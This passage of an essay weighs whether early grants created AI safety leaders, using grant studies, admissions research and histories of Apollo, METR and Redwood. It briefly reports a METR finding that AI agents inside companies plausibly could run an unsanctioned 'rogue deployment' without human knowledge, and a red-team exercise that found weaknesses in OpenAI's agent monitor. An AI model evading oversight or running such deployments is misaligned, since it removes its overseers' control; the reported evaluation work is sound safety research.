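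The two results concern different firms, so they don't show that coaching works and money doesn't. The first cutoff separates the weakest start-ups in the programme from the best of those outside it, while the second falls among the stronger start-ups already in the programme. Perhaps $40,000 greatly helps good start-ups but does little for weak ones. Every start-up in the school also had the cash, so the study can't show what coaching would have done without it. Only 59 start-ups went through the school, and Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board at the time.

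It is also unclear whether the teaching caused the effect, since it amounted to only half an hour a month. The programme advertised the chosen start-ups on its website and in news releases, and investors may have taken that as a mark of quality, in which case part of the effect came from certification. It would be just as hard to tell which part of an AI safety fellowship mattered if it combined supervision, contacts and a well-known name.

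### Average careers and leading ones

The grant studies cover only researchers. The best evidence on who reaches the top of society more generally comes from university admissions. Graduates of twelve elite American colleges (the eight in the Ivy League, plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) make up less than half a percent of Americans but a quarter of US senators and more than a tenth of Fortune 500 chief executives. These colleges can admit almost anyone they like, so their alumni's success, like that of a funder's grantees, could reflect who was chosen rather than the help they received.

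Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, avoided this selection problem by studying applicants on waiting lists. A college might admit one of them because its orchestra needs an oboist, which has little to do with how the person's career will go. To check this, they compared how applicants admitted from one college's waiting list and those rejected from it had done at other elite colleges. If the first college had spotted hidden talent, the others should sometimes have spotted it too. The admitted applicants had done no better at the other colleges, which suggests that the final choice was close to luck.

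Attending one of these colleges instead of an average leading state university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It nearly doubled the chance of going to an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working for a prestigious firm. (The study defines prestigious firms as ones that employ unusually many graduates of these colleges without paying exceptional wages, so the last figure is perhaps less surprising than it sounds.)

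This finding is compatible with an older and better-known result that appears to contradict it. In 2002 the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger compared students who had got into similar colleges but chosen different ones, and found that going to a more selective college did little for average earnings. Chetty and colleagues, in a 2023 version of their study, got the same result for averages when they applied that method to their own data, and their waiting-list method also showed only a small effect on average earnings. But both methods showed a large effect on reaching the very top. Dale and Krueger had estimated only the effect on averages, perhaps because they had too few students to measure rarer outcomes.

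The same thing could happen in AI safety. Suppose that of 100 applicants near a fellowship's cut-off, 60 would end up working in the field with or without a place, but 6 would go on to lead something if all were admitted, compared with 4 if none were. The study Thomas-Walters proposed would mainly count jobs in the field, and by that measure the fellowship would have no effect, even though it increased the number of leaders by half. Funders who believe their money mattered most for future leaders could therefore be right even if placement figures showed no effect, but they would need a very large study to prove it.

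### How far does this carry over to AI safety?

In the invented example from earlier, half of the fund's 20 grantees became leaders, compared with a tenth of the people it turned down, a gap of 40 percentage points. If grants accounted for about a quarter of that gap, as they did for later funding in the six-funder study, they added 10 points, or 2 leaders. With the Dutch figure of 40%, they added 16 points, or about 3 leaders. (The Dutch figure compares the best applicants with the worst, so it isn't quite the same measure.) Either way, most of the 10 successful grantees would have become leaders without the money. But both figures come from academic science, and AI safety before 2022 differed in ways that could make the true figure higher or lower.

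The best reason to expect a larger effect in AI safety is that rejected applicants had few other funders to approach. A rejected medical researcher could try another charity or government agency, and the American ones could return to the NIH. Someone the Long-Term Future Fund turned down in 2019 could approach Open Philanthropy and not many others, and some of those funders were backing the same people. Chetty and colleagues found much larger effects for students whose fallback was a weaker college, as this argument would predict. The argument is most convincing for independent research, career changes and new organisations, which universities had no budget for.

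Losing an applicant probably also hurt AI safety more than it hurt medicine or Dutch science. Most of the Dutch near misses stayed in academia and continued their research. Someone who failed to get an AI safety grant in 2019 might have gone to a software company or a bank, as Neel Nanda nearly did, and the field would have lost all their work. Jacob and Lefgren compare scientists who have a grant with scientists who are still doing science without one, whereas in AI safety the alternative was often someone who no longer worked on the problem. The weak effects on publications should therefore not reassure sceptics much.

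The size of the grants suggests the opposite. A Veni is worth €250,000, and an NIH grant several times that. Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's early awards to individuals were between $10,000 and $50,000, about what Start-Up Chile gave its participants. In that programme, cash and office space alone had no detectable effect. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship provided around $218,000 per fellow, which is closer to a Veni, but its fellows were already doing doctorates. Programmes such as MATS, which added supervision and contacts to a stipend, look more like the part of Start-Up Chile that worked.

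An early success is also more likely to lead to others in academia. Scientists compete for one grant after another, and winning the first makes the next application more likely, as it did for the Dutch winners. Before ChatGPT, AI safety had few such successive competitions, and its leaders often got their positions by founding an organisation or by being one of the few people available when a post opened. Universities may also count the grants someone has won when deciding whether to make them a professor. The rise from 19% to 28% in Dutch professorships is therefore a poor guide to anyone's chance of running a safety team. Start-Up Chile is a closer comparison for founders, but the outcomes measured there were whether firms raised money and hired people, and an AI safety organisation can do both without making AI safer.

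Comparing applicants near the cutoff reveals little about the strongest candidates, but evidence from other fields mildly favours the funders, because early breaks seemed to help talented people too. Traag and colleagues' model suggests that early success made people more likely to apply again across the whole range of applicants, though it has to infer quality from citations and review scores. Chetty and colleagues found that the effects of attending an elite college were about as large for students who had also got into a state university, and so were not on the margin, as for those on the waiting list. The effects also did not vary noticeably with test scores. But a top student choosing between Princeton and Michigan will attend a good university either way, and nobody knows whether the best AI safety applicants of 2019 had similarly good alternatives.

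The finding about persistence seems most likely to carry over to AI safety. In the American, Dutch and six-funder data, people who narrowly lost were more likely to stop trying, and AI safety was a small field with few funders, which gave rejected applicants little reason to continue. This may also be the effect that lasted the shortest time in AI safety. Someone who gave up on the field after a rejection in 2020 had a powerful new reason to return by 2023, while the Dutch scientists who missed a Veni by one place had no comparable reason.

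## Would ChatGPT have brought the same people in anyway?

That new reason to return gives sceptics an argument that does not depend on how well funders chose. Before November 2022, people who feared an AI catastrophe had to take the danger largely on trust, and few employers would pay them to work on it. ChatGPT let anyone see what the technology could do. Within months, eminent scientists were warning about AI in the newspapers, and the British government was setting up a body to study the risks. Many able people then took up the subject without having had an early grant. The early grantees had cared about AI risk for longer than these newcomers, so they should have been at least as quick to respond. On this argument, most of them would be in the field by now even without the grants, which added only the years they would otherwise have spent outside it.

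If this is right, early grants that seemed to create careers in AI safety only made them start sooner. Marta's grant seemed to have added a whole career to the field when she turned down the bank in 2021, but if ChatGPT would have drawn her out of the bank in 2023, the grant added only about two years. Some sceptics apply the same reasoning to institutions. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that the Australian government's interest in an AI safety institute "might have just happened anyway", since the government's public statements focus on deepfake pornography and jobs.

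The argument is more convincing about people in general than about any particular person. Someone who arrived in 2023 shows that ChatGPT could bring people into AI safety, but not that it would have brought in a particular 2019 grantee. But ChatGPT also drew people into other AI work. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the technology investor Ian Hogarth (2023) wrote that a "huge wave of capital and talent" had gone into building human-level AI since the release. A banker with a statistics degree who wanted a new career might have joined an AI start-up in 2023 instead of a safety team.

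### Did the field grow faster after ChatGPT?

If ChatGPT brought in large numbers of people who needed no earlier help, growth should have sped up after 2022. McAleese has twice estimated the size of the field by listing organisations and judging how many people at each work full-time on AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put it at about 400 people shortly before ChatGPT's release, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put it at about 1,100.

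| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The field as a whole grew quickly, but technical research shows no sign of a surge. McAleese's 2022 model implied that the number of technical researchers had been rising by about 28% a year since 2000, slightly faster than it rose after ChatGPT's release. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who estimated that the field was much smaller but growing at a similar rate, from about 30 researchers in 2017 to 100 in 2022, or 27% a year.

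People were already entering AI safety before ChatGPT. In a later analysis, McAleese found that growth in technical organisations sped up around 2020. Early funding may have caused this, but so may GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, which impressed specialists well before the public took an interest.

The sceptics' argument fits non-technical work much better, since the number of people doing it grew fivefold just as governments and the public began to pay attention. The increase would be ninefold if the 2022 starting figure were 55 people rather than 100, as one commenter concluded after going through the list. ChatGPT therefore seems to have mattered more for policy than for technical research, and a policy specialist funded in 2019 is more likely than a technical researcher to have entered the field later without that funding.

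McAleese's old forecast allows a crude estimate of the release's effect. The trend fitted to the 2022 data predicted 484 technical workers in 2025, and McAleese counted 604. If the field would have followed that trend without ChatGPT, the release added 120 people, a fifth of the 2025 total. The later list also includes organisations that the first one missed, so the true excess may be smaller. But the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month as the release, which shut down a large AI safety funder, so growth without ChatGPT might have fallen below the trend.

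The growth rates from before 2022 also depend on guesses about how organisations grew. McAleese's first model assumed that each one grew steadily from nothing. The second assumed that each had been its present size since the year it opened, and McAleese has accepted that this makes the early totals too high.

Even perfect headcounts would not show whether ChatGPT would have brought the early grantees into AI safety anyway. The grantees who stayed were already among the 400 people counted in 2022, and the 700 or more who came later are different people. Data on the applicants whom funders turned down between 2018 and 2021 would be more informative, particularly the years in which they entered AI safety, if they ever did. A jump in entries in 2023 and 2024 would support the sceptics. If most of those applicants were still in other careers, that would suggest ChatGPT was a poor substitute for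 a grant in bringing people into the field.

### Wanting to enter and getting in

Applications to training programmes measure interest more directly than headcounts do. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives completed applications for five successive cohorts: 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and, for summer 2026, 2,210. All five came after ChatGPT, so they can't show what its release changed, but they do show that interest didn't rise all at once. Applications fell between the first two of these cohorts, and the biggest jump, of 71%, came about three years after the release, when people had already seen far more capable systems than the original ChatGPT.

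MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before, which leaves roughly 1,640 first-timers. According to MATS (2026), the programme made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

The sceptics' argument holds only if the early grantees would have got into the field after ChatGPT, not just wanted to. ChatGPT led many more people to want to work on AI safety, which made each place harder to win. Places were already competitive, and people strong enough to win an early grant would presumably have done better than most in a later round. But some would have applied once or twice, been rejected, and gone back to their old jobs.

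Bergal noted a shift from entering the field through effective altruism to encountering AI safety directly. This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that a student who would once have needed a philosophy-minded friend or a campus group can now start from the news. The support is weaker if the two routes attract different people, since someone persuaded by a discussion of ethics in 2018 would not necessarily have been persuaded by ChatGPT in 2023. The direct route also often leads through programmes that early funding built.

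Adam Kaufman credited fellow students with making a safety career thinkable, and also came to see the problem as more urgent as language models kept getting smarter. The sceptics' argument relies on this growing urgency. But Kaufman imagines feeling more depressed and confused about what to do without Harvard's AI safety club, so better models can worry people without showing them how to act on that worry.

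### Hinton, Hogarth and Bengio

Some of the most prominent people who took up AI risk around 2023 gained influence within weeks, which seems to show that nobody needed to start earlier.

Fortune (2023) reported in May that Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous of them, had resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, having "suddenly switched" his views on whether it would become more intelligent than people. Hinton said in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" until then. He changed his mind because of PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, rather than ChatGPT. If PaLM was enough, the cause was general progress in AI, and another system would probably have had the same effect if OpenAI had never released a chatbot.

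Hinton hardly needed anyone to pay for a career change. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes him as a 75-year-old emeritus professor and Google vice president who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Newspapers covered his warnings because of that record. Speaking out also didn't make him a safety leader in the narrow sense, since he left his job without founding or heading anything, and he told Lazarus that technical work was getting harder with age.

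Ian Hogarth is the best case for the sceptics, because he had not made a career in AI safety before he was chosen to lead a government programme on it. His essay about the race to build AI appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. That June, the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would chair a new body with an initial £100 million for AI safety research, reporting directly to the prime minister.

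But Hogarth already had experience in AI and concerns about it. Hogarth had built a system for labelling breast-cancer images in 2005, backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014, and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* describes concerns that had been growing for "the past few years" and hardened into fear at a dinner in February 2023. The extract from the essay also discloses a small shareholding in Anthropic, which had 42% of its team working on alignment in 2021. As an investor, Hogarth had spent those years acquiring the knowledge and contacts that the taskforce wanted.

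Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, seems to be another convert whom nobody had funded. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI. He followed the argument but still thought the danger was too distant to affect his choice of research. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and the release of the stronger GPT-4 added to his worry. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and came to expect it in 5 to 20 years. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and the winter and much of the spring he then spent adjusting.

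Bengio had received early funding more than five years before ChatGPT, so he is not a clear example of what ChatGPT could do without such funding. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) announces $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at his institute, including $1.6 million for Bengio and close colleagues. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, a listing in its grants database, records a second award of $237,931. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* records another $2 million but gives no date, so that money may have come after ChatGPT.

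It is hard to say how much that grant did. Open Philanthropy thought the institute was already fairly well funded, and gave Bengio the $400,000 a year he said the group could use productively. It mainly hoped that talented students at the laboratory would take up safety research. Bengio's interest may also predate the grant, since he mentions in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had followed the topic for about a decade. A commenter on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a forum thread from the time, remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with the change. That is one person's recollection, but the conference was itself part of the early effort to build the field.

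Bengio describes 2023 as the turning point. The grant, the book and the conference had not been enough to redirect Bengio's research, which weakens funders' claims to credit for the later career, including the founding of the safety nonprofit LawZero in 2025. But when ChatGPT came out, Bengio already knew the arguments and several people who worked on them. In the 2023 essay, Bengio thanks David Krueger, a former student whose Cambridge research group the Long-Term Future Fund had supported. Early exposure may have shortened the months of adjustment or made the conclusion easier to accept.

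Neither Hinton nor Hogarth mentions a safety grant in these accounts, and both had ample means, but Bengio's case is a reason to check the records before calling anyone unfunded. The comparison should also include eminent people who were not persuaded. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and publicly dismissed the danger in 2023. Bengio spends much of his essay trying to understand why able colleagues disagreed so sharply. He suggests that accepting the danger is painful for anyone who has built a career and an identity on advancing AI, because it puts the value of their own work in doubt. That could apply to a student who would have spent 2018 to 2022 building AI systems if a grant had not steered them into safety research.

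These careers do show that people with standing earned elsewhere can gain influence over AI safety very quickly, though the standing itself took much longer to acquire. Bengio had been doing research since 1986, and Hinton for about 50 years. A typical early grantee was a student or had recently been one, and without the grant would have had at most a few years in another career to draw on by 2023. Those years might have served almost as well if spent as a doctoral student in a leading machine-learning laboratory, but would have been much less useful if spent in an ordinary software job.

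### What a grant made in 2018 would have bought

An example with invented numbers illustrates how ChatGPT could have reduced a grant's effect. A fund pays Tomas to begin AI safety research in January 2018. Without the grant, he would have had a 10% chance of entering the field each January from 2018 to 2022, and ChatGPT would have raised that chance to 40% each January from 2023 to 2026.

Without any grant, the chance that Tomas would still be outside AI safety after five years is 0.9^5, or 59%. Four more years at the higher rate bring it down to about 8%, so the chance that he would have entered by the end of 2026 is 92%. Had the yearly chance stayed at 10%, it would be only 61%. Someone asked in a 2026 survey whether he would have ended up in AI safety anyway should answer "almost certainly".

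The grant still gave Tomas about 4.5 more expected years in the field. That is the sum of the chances that he would have been outside it in each year without the grant: 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and 59% for 2018 to 2022, then 35%, 21%, 13% and 8% for 2023 to 2026. About 3.7 of those years fall before 2023, too early for ChatGPT to have brought him in.

Other assumptions about his prospects give different results.

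| Yearly chance, 2018–2022 | Yearly chance, 2023–2026 | Would have entered by end of 2026 | Expected years gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 76% | 5.1 |
| 10% | 40% | 92% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 80% | over 99% | 3.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 98% | 2.2 |

Raising the later chance from 10% to 80% takes away less than two years. Raising the earlier chance from 10% to 30% takes away more, as the third and last rows show. So the possibility that the grantee was already entering the field is a better reason to doubt the value of an early grant than the possibility that ChatGPT would have brought them in later. Someone like Hendrycks, who was doing a doctorate on safe AI before the fellowship, belongs nearer the last row or beyond it.

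ChatGPT weakens claims about whole careers more severely. Over the 20 years from 2018, a grant to Tomas would have been worth 7.9 expected years if his chance of entering the field anyway had stayed at 10% a year. If that chance rises to 40% a year from 2023, the grant is worth 4.6. A funder could reasonably have used the first figure in 2018, but should no longer claim it.

The example treats everybody as alike, which makes the sceptics' case look stronger than it is. Suppose half of such grantees would have had a 20% yearly chance of entering the field without a grant before ChatGPT and an 80% chance after it, while the other half would never have entered. The average chances are still 10% and 40%, but only about half the group would have entered by the end of 2026, compared with 92% in Tomas's case, and the grants would have gained an average of 5.9 years. The grants created the careers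 of those who would never have entered otherwise, and ChatGPT didn't change that. Whether the grants created careers or only started them sooner therefore depends on how many early grantees ChatGPT could have brought in.

### When a few years decide who leads

Entering the field four or five years earlier matters more at some times than at others. Suppose an employer opens a leading post in January 2023 and wants someone with at least two years in the field. Tomas qualifies with the 2018 grant. Without it, there is a 34% chance that he would have entered by January 2021 and so qualified too. For a similar post in January 2026, his chance of qualifying without the grant is 79%. The grant therefore raises his chance of qualifying by 66 percentage points in 2023 but only 21 in 2026. Early entry matters most if leading posts opened soon after ChatGPT's release and the people who got them stayed.

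A few years' head start matters little if people can gain experience quickly. In the discussion below *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one participant says that people, including some university students, often go from first taking an interest to doing useful work in under a year. Someone who started in 2023 and was doing useful work by 2024 would not have been far behind a 2019 grantee for an ordinary research job. Leading is harder because a founder needs an idea worth pursuing, colleagues and a funder's trust. Hogarth had most of these from another career, but few people in their twenties do.

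Marius Hobbhahn's history is an unusually clear example of the difference between whether someone enters the field and when. Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015 and went on to study machine learning in preparation for safety work, so ChatGPT was not needed to bring Hobbhahn into the field. But the personal grant of 2022 removed worries about money and a stable career, and Hobbhahn began research on the side while still a doctoral student. At MATS in early 2023, Hobbhahn concluded that nobody was testing models for deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims, and this led to Apollo Research. Had Hobbhahn finished the doctorate first and reached the same conclusion in 2025, another organisation might already have been doing the work.

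Progress in AI may also change how much an early start matters. Another participant in the same discussion guesses that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If so, head starts would become permanent, because late entrants would find it hard to build a comparable record once the tasks they would have learned on are gone. Others reply that newcomers can use the same systems to make up for missing experience, and that much of the useful work is not research, in which case head starts would soon disappear.

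The date of the grant also matters. If the fund had first paid Tomas in January 2022, with the same yearly chances, it would have gained only 2.1 expected years by the end of 2026, but more than half of that time would have fallen in 2023 or later, when employers were looking for people. The 2018 grant added twice as much expected time, but most of it came before there were many jobs to fill. Those early years could help him become a leader only if he gained skills, papers or colleagues that a newcomer in 2023 did not have.

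## Did early money create posts, reputations and a head start?

A newcomer in 2023 could read the same papers as Tomas, but could not so easily match the organisation he and his colleagues had spent those years building. Selection explains why a funder's grantees were able people, but it doesn't explain how the organisations that gave them leadership jobs came to exist.

In 2021, Redwood Research's leaders, who were starting an organisation themselves, thought a shortage of organisations was already holding the field back. Answering questions online that October, they guessed that about 100 people worked on AI alignment because they feared a catastrophe: 30 at specialist organisations, 30 at AI companies, 30 at universities, 10 working independently and none in government. They thought another 30 to 100 people would start "if the right institutions existed". On those figures, new employers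 could have enlarged the field by 30 to 100% without persuading anyone new.

These were very rough guesses by people who were hiring at the time and believed in what they were building. If the field was closer to the 300 technical researchers that McAleese counted a year later, the same recruits would have grown it by only 10 to 33%. But the guesses were made before ChatGPT, so hindsight can't have shaped them.

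### Apollo, METR and Redwood

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, received two small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). He got $30,103 in February for research and $50,000 in May to try out a programme for moving promising people into AI safety faster. The research grant paid for nine months of independent work alongside a doctorate, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, which gives July as the award date.

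MATS came next, in early 2023. Hobbhahn says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the programme provided time to develop a research plan, run many experiments and find the first members of a team. Hobbhahn also says there that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". In a quotation that MATS uses to attract applicants, Hobbhahn says "almost certainly" instead of "definitely".

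Apollo Research opened on 30 May 2023 with a team of eight and Rethink Priorities, an established research charity, as its fiscal sponsor. Apollo announced that it had enough money to start but was $1.4 million short for its first year, and that it would hire once it had closed the gap. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 the following month, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700.

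The large sums arrived after ChatGPT's release. Hobbhahn's two personal grants come to about $80,000, and the start-up grant was nineteen times as big. Early funders can say they supported the founder and built the programme where the plan took shape, but later money turned the plan into an organisation. Without that money in June 2023, Apollo might have stayed a team of eight looking for donors.

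Hobbhahn's history before the grants also supports the sceptics' case. Hobbhahn read *Superintelligence* in 2015 and then trained in machine learning in order to work on safety, so did not need a funder to point out the problem. The grantmakers noted that Hobbhahn had already published good safety research on a specialist forum and belonged to a highly selective German scholarship foundation. Hobbhahn's CV dates that scholarship to 2017 and lists a part-time fellowship from June 2022 at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Someone with that record would very probably have done safety research somewhere even without the grants.

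But founding Apollo in May 2023 took more than one such person. Lucius Bushnaq, another of the eight, had shared a $125,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund a year earlier to study how neural networks come to divide into separate parts. So at least two of the starting team had received early grants, and according to Apollo's announcement, many of the team had already worked together. Without early funding, Hobbhahn would probably still have become a safety researcher, but it is much less likely that the same group would have known each other, been available and agreed on a plan at the same time.

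When Apollo launched, ARC Evals was already testing AI models for dangerous abilities. It was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded. According to Apollo's announcement, ARC Evals examined a wide range of abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself or acquire resources, mostly by watching what the model did. Apollo planned to concentrate on deception and to look inside models as well. Without Apollo, the field would have had less work on deception, but it would still have had people testing models.

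The early funding of ARC Evals, which later became METR, is easier to date. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) records a further $1.25 million over two years, awarded in the month ChatGPT appeared. According to METR's *Updates*, 2023 was the evaluation team's first full year of operation, so it must have started during 2022. It became a separate nonprofit in December 2023.

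METR is now unusually powerful for an outside body. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the study described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. METR also developed an early method for tying a company's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models, and many AI developers have since adopted policies based on that idea.

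METR's early funding was at most about $1.5 million, since ARC also did other research. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. Sceptics can reasonably say that donors with this much to give would have paid someone to do the work. The early funders can answer that these donors were backing a team with four years of experience, and that a team starting in 2026 would have had no comparable record.

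Of the three, Redwood depended most clearly on early philanthropy, which made all of its first-year work possible. Its chief executive began working there in mid-2021, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. It had ten staff by that October. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on Redwood, it had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy later added $10.7 million for another 18 months. No government was paying for such work in 2021, and ChatGPT's release was more than a year away.

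Not all ten people were new to the field. Shlegeris came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a much older AI safety organisation, so his post at Redwood moved him within the field. Staff still move between these organisations. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist in early 2026 and is now listed among METR's technical staff. When one early-funded organisation hires from another, counting the posts at both overstates how many leaders the money added.

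An organisation can also exist without achieving anything. Redwood's leaders said in 2021 that they saw a big risk of completing their projects and finding them useless. They were then trying to train a language model never to continue a story so that someone got hurt. They didn't expect this method to solve the problems they cared about, but hoped it would lead to better methods. Redwood has at least remained useful to others. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found new weaknesses.

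### What does a credential add?

A grant can help someone's career even if they never spend the money. An employer who knows nothing else about a 24-year-old may know that their fellowship rejects most applicants, and may take admission as a sign of quality. Economists call this certification. Nobody could separate its effect on Start-Up Chile's best firms from the effect of the coaching they received, and the same difficulty arises in AI safety.

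MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, and 123 people responded. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional contacts 24 times, a mentor's reference 21 times, individual support from MATS staff 13 times and other things 6 times. Résumés and references together make up 51 of the 126 mentions, or 40%, compared with 25% for skills.

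The 40% is probably too high for certification alone. Doing good research also strengthens a résumé, and an employer may care about the research rather than where it was done. Alumni who were doing well were also more likely to respond. Most respondents had attended recent cohorts, so their answers are better evidence of how a known programme helps people today than of what its name was worth in 2022, when few employers can have heard of it.

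Two grants from March 2023 show the difference between certification and achievement. Four researchers asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $167,480 to continue a project they had begun at MATS. The fund manager who assessed the application worried that none of them had an established research record, but found it much more attractive because of certification in the form of strong references from two researchers, including John Wentworth. Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 to start Leap Labs, which studies how AI models work internally. The manager on that grant was persuaded mainly by research Rumbelow had done at MATS, including the discovery of words that made language models behave strangely. MATS had helped to produce an achievement that a funder could judge directly.

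Whether a credential adds leaders depends on what employers and donors would do without it. For example, ten people might each want to found a safety organisation. Two would succeed, but a donor can't tell which two, and refuses to back anyone with less than an even chance of success. Each appears to have a 20% chance, so the donor backs nobody. If a fellowship then admits each of the two good founders with a probability of 80% and each of the other eight with a probability of 10%, it admits an average of 1.6 good founders and 0.8 weak ones, so a fellow has a 67% chance of being good. The donor now backs every fellow, and the field gains an average of 1.6 good organisations.

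By contrast, a government determined to fill its one post has a 20% chance of getting a good leader if it chooses at random from the ten, and a 67% chance if it chooses a fellow. The credential improves the choice, which is valuable, but there is one leader either way. If the government could already tell who was good by reading the candidates' work, the fellowship would not improve the choice. It might decide which of two equally good candidates gets the post, in which case one gains exactly what the other loses.

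Before ChatGPT, people who wanted to found AI safety organisations mostly dealt with donors who could decline to fund anyone, so a reputation from an early grant could lead to an organisation that would not otherwise have existed. Once companies and governments had safety posts to fill, such a reputation more often determined who got them. This suggests that a reputation from an early grant did more for the field when the grantee founded something than when they applied for a job.

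The donors' endorsements were also less independent than they looked. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so support from both did not quite amount to two separate endorsements. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's three-person board in 2021 with Paul Christiano and Redwood's chief executive. Wentworth, whose reference helped the four researchers, had received $180,000 from the same fund six months earlier. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people, and those involved may have judged very well. But if they misjudged someone, the next funder was likely to repeat the mistake.

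Not every early grant was a strong signal to employers. From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund approved 37% of applications, counting those it rejected without a full assessment in the total. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship accepted about 1% of applicants in 2021. An employer could learn far more from the fellowship than from a grant, but would probably have noticed most fellows anyway because of their universities and publications.

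A credential's value also depends on the reputation of whoever issued it. Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that connections to effective altruism had gone from a slight advantage in 2022 to a moderate liability in 2023 for a grantee who was talking to American regulators about prediction markets. The grantee disagreed, but the movement had just lost its most prominent donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, in the collapse of FTX. Some early grantees' credentials may have become less useful in public life just as governments began to look for experts.

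Grants can also change how recipients see themselves. Hobbhahn says the personal grant motivated him because someone else had thought the work worth betting money on. Aric Floyd, who now presents the video series AI in Context, was struck by how much the Icecone workshop's organisers spent per attendee. He took it as "a big, costly signal" that he in particular ought to be thinking about AI risk. Such encouragement can bring in someone who would not otherwise have tried, without taking a post from anyone else. This fits the evidence from Dutch science, where people who narrowly missed a grant were less likely to apply for the next one.

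### Who was ready when governments started hiring?

Redwood's leaders counted nobody in government in October 2021. Less than two years later, Britain had set up its taskforce, and the United States followed with an AI Safety Institute. Both needed some people who already knew how to test advanced models for danger, and few people did.

By April 2024 the American institute had a leadership team of seven. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, was in charge of designing tests for the most advanced models. He came from ARC, which had received early funding. The other six (Elizabeth Kelly, Elham Tabassi, Adam Russell, Mara Quintero Campbell, Rob Reich and Mark Latonero) came from government or universities. So at most six of the seven had never benefited from early funding, and the number may be lower because a grant to a university laboratory is easy to miss, as it was with Bengio.

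The evidence from Britain was also mixed. Ian Hogarth came to the taskforce from technology investment. David Krueger, whose Cambridge research group had received early support from the Long-Term Future Fund, worked with the taskforce in 2023 as it planned its research.

On the whole, this supports the sceptics. Governments found people who weren't early grantees to run an institute, manage its staff and negotiate with other countries. Early funding seems to have mattered in the specialised job of testing models, though even that example is ambiguous. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI before he founded ARC, so the grants to ARC can't have made him an expert. They gave him an independent place to work and let him build a team that outlasted his time there.

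That team may have mattered more to governments than any one appointment. Apollo was a partner of the British taskforce within months of opening. METR works with the taskforce's successor, now called the AI Security Institute, which also donates to METR, and the European Union's AI Office pays METR for technical help. A government that needed expertise in 2023 could draw on an existing organisation instead of recruiting its members one at a time. Counting only the early grantees on a government's payroll therefore understates how much that government relied on them.

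AI companies were less dependent on early grants, because some had been employing safety researchers for years. Neel Nanda's path to Anthropic shows how earlier organisations could still help. Nanda chose a year of internships over finance, including ones at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, both academic centres working on the risks of advanced AI. Nanda now thinks the Oxford research was fairly useless and describes the Berkeley internship as a bit of a mess. The main benefit of the year was meeting people in the field and seeing that it offered real jobs. Nanda then got an offer from Anthropic, found a suitable mentor and specialism there, and was very unlikely to leave the field after that. But a third internship that year was at DeepMind, which paid for its own staff, so philanthropy was only part of the route.

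### Who taught the newcomers?

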